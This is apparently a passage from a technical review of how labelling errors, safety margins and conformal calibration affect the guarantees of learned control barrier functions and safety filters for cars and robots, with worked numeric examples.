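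In the worst case, no invariant set remains except the empty set. If all the recordings come from moving cars, the labels might mark every speed below 1 m/s as unsafe. A car heading for the wall from 100 m away would then have to keep moving at 1 m/s or more, so it would hit the wall within 100 seconds. Only the empty set would meet all the conditions for a certified set. Training will still return some function h, but a car using a filter based on h will eventually reach a state where no control satisfies the constraint. The theorem doesn't cover the car's behavior in that state, which depends on how the designer handles an unsolvable quadratic program.

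### Why the average error rate says little

Suppose there are two false-safe patches, and no control can prevent a crash once the car enters either one. The first covers 0.01% of the states but lies on a path that the car takes in nine runs out of ten. The second covers 5% of the states, at speeds the car reaches in one run out of a thousand. If the trained barrier follows the labels, the first patch causes 900 times as many crashes as the second, even though the second contains 500 times as many label errors.

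A safety filter can make this worse. If a driver keeps pushing towards the wall, the filter stops them where h is correct but lets them through where h is wrongly positive. The system therefore tends to leave the viability kernel through the mislabelled regions.

Ordinary statistical guarantees don't cover the new states that a filter leads the system into. The usual solution, as Tabbara and Sibai describe it, is to run the filter, label the states the system visits, retrain, and repeat until the distribution of states stops changing. Standard generalisation bounds then apply to the states the system will reach under the filter. But each round runs an unfinished filter on the system, and this may cause the failures the filter is supposed to prevent.

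A guarantee that averages over time has a similar weakness. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts when a filter switches from the normal controller to the safest policy it has learned. The method bounds the average rate at which the true outcome falls outside the predicted range. A limit of 1% over 10,000 steps allows about 100 such errors. At 50 steps a second, they could all occur in the two seconds before a collision.

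Testing more often near h = 0 helps, because errors matter most there. Similarly, once Qin and colleagues have a barrier, they occasionally start the driving policy's training runs from states on the barrier's boundary.

### Experiments that change the labels

No published study appears to have flipped a known share of labels at random and measured the effect on a learned barrier function. For filters that work from camera images, Nakamura and colleagues leave to future work how errors in one learned component affect the final guarantee. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that change the labelling rule.

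*GCBF+* simulates the current learned controller for T steps from each state. It labels the state unsafe if it is already a collision, safe if the simulation has no collisions, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. As with the braking car, a short horizon gives false-safe labels. In tests with robots that have limited acceleration, the share of robots that never collided fell at T = 4. Results barely changed between T = 8 and T = 32. At T = 64 no robot collided, but only 98% reached their goals, which the paper attributes to slower training. It describes a large drop in safety at small T in one passage and mild sensitivity to T in another, and it doesn't count how many labels were wrong.

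The method's predecessor required h to be positive at every collision-free state. It did about as well as the newer method for robots that set their velocity directly, but much worse for all the others. False-safe labels could explain this pattern, but the two methods also train their controllers differently.

*Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it changes the labelling rule and keeps the other training settings fixed. The old rule uses a warning region around each robot and a cone of directions that lead to a collision, while the new one uses the distance between robots and how fast they are approaching each other. With 128 robots and no obstacles, the new rule raised the success rate by 26 to 31 points, depending on the horizon. With 32 obstacles, the gain was 15 to 21 points, and safety was higher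 at every horizon. Changing the labels alone can therefore make a large difference, although the experiment doesn't show which errors the old rule made.

Yang and Sibai's quadrotor, which crashed eleven times as often with inferred labels as with true ones, points the same way.

Li, Li and Chen (2026), in *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, try to remove harmful training data. Their filter adjusts α as it runs, using a network that predicts how dangerous each setting would be. The network is trained on simulation data, and Li, Li and Chen argue that noisy labels near the boundary distort its predictions most where the risk is highest. They estimate whether training on each sample raised the error on the most dangerous quarter of the test data, and delete the worst 10% of samples. The root-mean-square prediction error fell by 35.6%. In a simulated field of 16 obstacles, the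 robot had no collisions, compared with three before.

Li and colleagues also prove how much prediction error the filter can tolerate. Let δ be the smallest margin by which the barrier condition would hold with perfect predictions. Let L₁ be how strongly the filter's setting affects that margin, and L₂ how strongly the predictions affect the setting. The system stays safe if the prediction error is at most

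δ/(L₁L₂)

at every state and setting. A lower root-mean-square error doesn't establish this, because the bound concerns the largest error. Nor does the method show that the deleted samples had wrong labels. If the test data come from the same simulator, they also share its systematic errors.

Safety filters can fail for reasons other than label errors, so collision counts alone can't measure the effect of those errors. In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026), adding a filter to a learned controller cut collisions from 19.4% to 10.8% in a setting with 20 obstacles. According to the review, the remaining collisions are consistent with constraints that conflict when the actuators are limited, and with errors from running the filter in discrete steps. An experiment that injected label errors would have to hold these other causes constant.

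### Adding a margin to the barrier

A common fix is to require h ≥ η instead of h ≥ 0, for some positive margin η. The table shows the share of held-out unsafe states that the filter would accept for the racing car of Vamsi and colleagues. It adds figures for the track walls to the earlier ones for obstacles.

| Margin η | Obstacles | Track walls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70% | 1.81% |
| 0.1 | 0.076% | 0.038% |
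| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

They used 0.2, the smallest tested margin with no errors. On the 12 layouts where the planner alone had been unsafe, the filter had no unsafe runs with or without the margin. The car's lowest value of h was 0.29 with the margin and 0.20 without it. The margin therefore kept the car further from the edge, but 12 runs are too few to show whether it prevents crashes.

The margin can also cover some errors in the labels. Each label is tanh(c/κ), where c is the best simulated clearance and κ sets the scale. If the network fits the labels exactly, h ≥ 0.2 means a simulated clearance of at least about 0.2κ, so the simulation can overestimate the clearance by up to that amount without making a lost state look safe. An obstacle missing from the simulation can cause a much larger error.

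### What zero errors in a test proves

If the filter accepts a share p of all unsafe states, the probability that it rejects all n unsafe states in an independently drawn sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. A test with no errors therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that p is below 3/n.

Vamsi and colleagues report error rates without counts. The 0.076% rate for obstacles requires at least about 1,300 unsafe states, because one error among fewer would give a higher rate. The 0.038% rate for walls requires at least about 2,600. If the tests were no larger than this, finding zero errors shows only that the true rates are below about 0.23% for obstacles and 0.12% for walls. Increasing the margin from 0.1 to 0.2 would then have removed only one error in each test.

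Choosing the margin on the same states also biases the result. The rule picks a margin with no errors on those states, so the observed error rate is always zero. If one could set the margin just above the highest h of any unsafe state in the sample, the true error rate would average 1/(n + 1), or about 0.08% for 1,300 states.

The 3/n bound still holds when the margin is chosen this way. A larger margin can only reject more states, so if a margin has no errors in the sample, every larger one has none either. The chosen margin can therefore have a true error rate above p only if the largest margin with such a rate also had no errors in the sample, which happens with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ.

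This argument doesn't extend to choosing between different networks. Suppose 20 networks each accept 0.3% of unsafe states, and their errors are independent. Each has about a 5% chance of making no errors on 1,000 unsafe test states, but there is a 64% chance that at least one will make none. A network chosen for its result on those states therefore needs to be tested again on fresh ones.

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) chooses a threshold with a more general method called Learn-then-Test. The method starts with the strictest threshold and tests whether the error rate is below a target. If the threshold passes, it tries the next one, and it stops at the first that fails. The paper uses this method to select recorded runs for training, with a limit of 25% on the share of selected runs that are unsafe. With 200 labelled runs, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of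 certifying a selection that breaks this limit. If the strictest threshold fails, it certifies nothing. It certified selections on only four of 15 benchmark tasks.

Haroon and Fleming's guarantee assumes that the 200 labels are correct. They take the labels from the benchmark's own cost function so that labelling errors don't affect the experiment. If a human labeller missed a fifth of the unsafe runs, regardless of score, a selection certified as at most 25% unsafe could actually be 31% unsafe.

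In all these calculations, n is the number of independent draws. States from the same run depend on one another, so 1,300 states from 13 runs may provide little more evidence than 13 independent states. Seo and colleagues therefore calibrate their uncertainty threshold on whole trajectories.

### Calibration with missing or wrong hazard labels

Conformal calibration also depends on the labels. Mootz and colleagues use a filter that rejects an action if its danger score reaches a threshold. They set the threshold using held-out hazards, which are actions after which the backup controller can't prevent failure. If a new hazard is exchangeable with these, the filter accepts it with probability at most δ. The labels determine which actions count as hazards, and different kinds of labelling error affect the guarantee differently.

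- If the labeller misses hazards at random, whatever their score, the remaining ones are still representative. The guarantee holds, but with fewer examples.
- If the labeller misses the hazards with the lowest danger scores, the threshold ends up too high. Suppose that δ is 2% and the labels miss the 10% of hazards that look least dangerous. The filter accepts all of these and 2% of the rest, which is 11.8% of all hazards.
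- If the labeller marks harmless actions as hazards, their low scores pull the threshold down. The filter then refuses more safe actions, but it doesn't accept more hazards.

Research on conformal prediction with noisy labels describes these cases in general terms. Let F be the share of true hazards that the filter refuses, and F̂ the share of labelled hazards that it refuses. Calibration ensures that F̂ is at least 1 − δ on average, but the engineer cares about F. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) analyses differences like F − F̂, which it calls the coverage inflation factor. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) notes that a guarantee for noisy labels doesn't automatically hold for the true ones, and cites a result that it does if F is at least F̂ at the chosen threshold. In the example with the missed hazards, F̂ is 98% and F is 88.2%, so the condition fails.

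*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) proves that the guarantee still holds with noisy labels in several idealised settings. Intuitively, a randomly wrong label usually fits the input badly, so it counts as a large model error during calibration and makes the calibration more conservative.

This is less likely to help a safety filter. If the training labels missed the same hazards as the calibration labels, the network learned to score those hazards as harmless. Its predictions then agree with the wrong calibration labels, so calibration does not reveal the problem.

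When the noise level is known, *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) can recover the threshold that clean labels would have given. It assumes that, given the true label, the labelling error doesn't depend on the input. Safety labels often break this assumption. For example, if the car's labels come from a 1.5-second braking simulation, every false-safe label is at a speed above 7.5 m/s, because a slower car stops before the simulation ends.

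Other methods calibrate a state's safety value instead of a yes-or-no label. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) measures how far a learned safety value exceeds a reference value on held-out states, then subtracts a high quantile of these errors from every prediction. If both values rely on a map that puts the wall 3 m too far away, they can agree perfectly, in which case the method subtracts nothing and the 3 m error remains.
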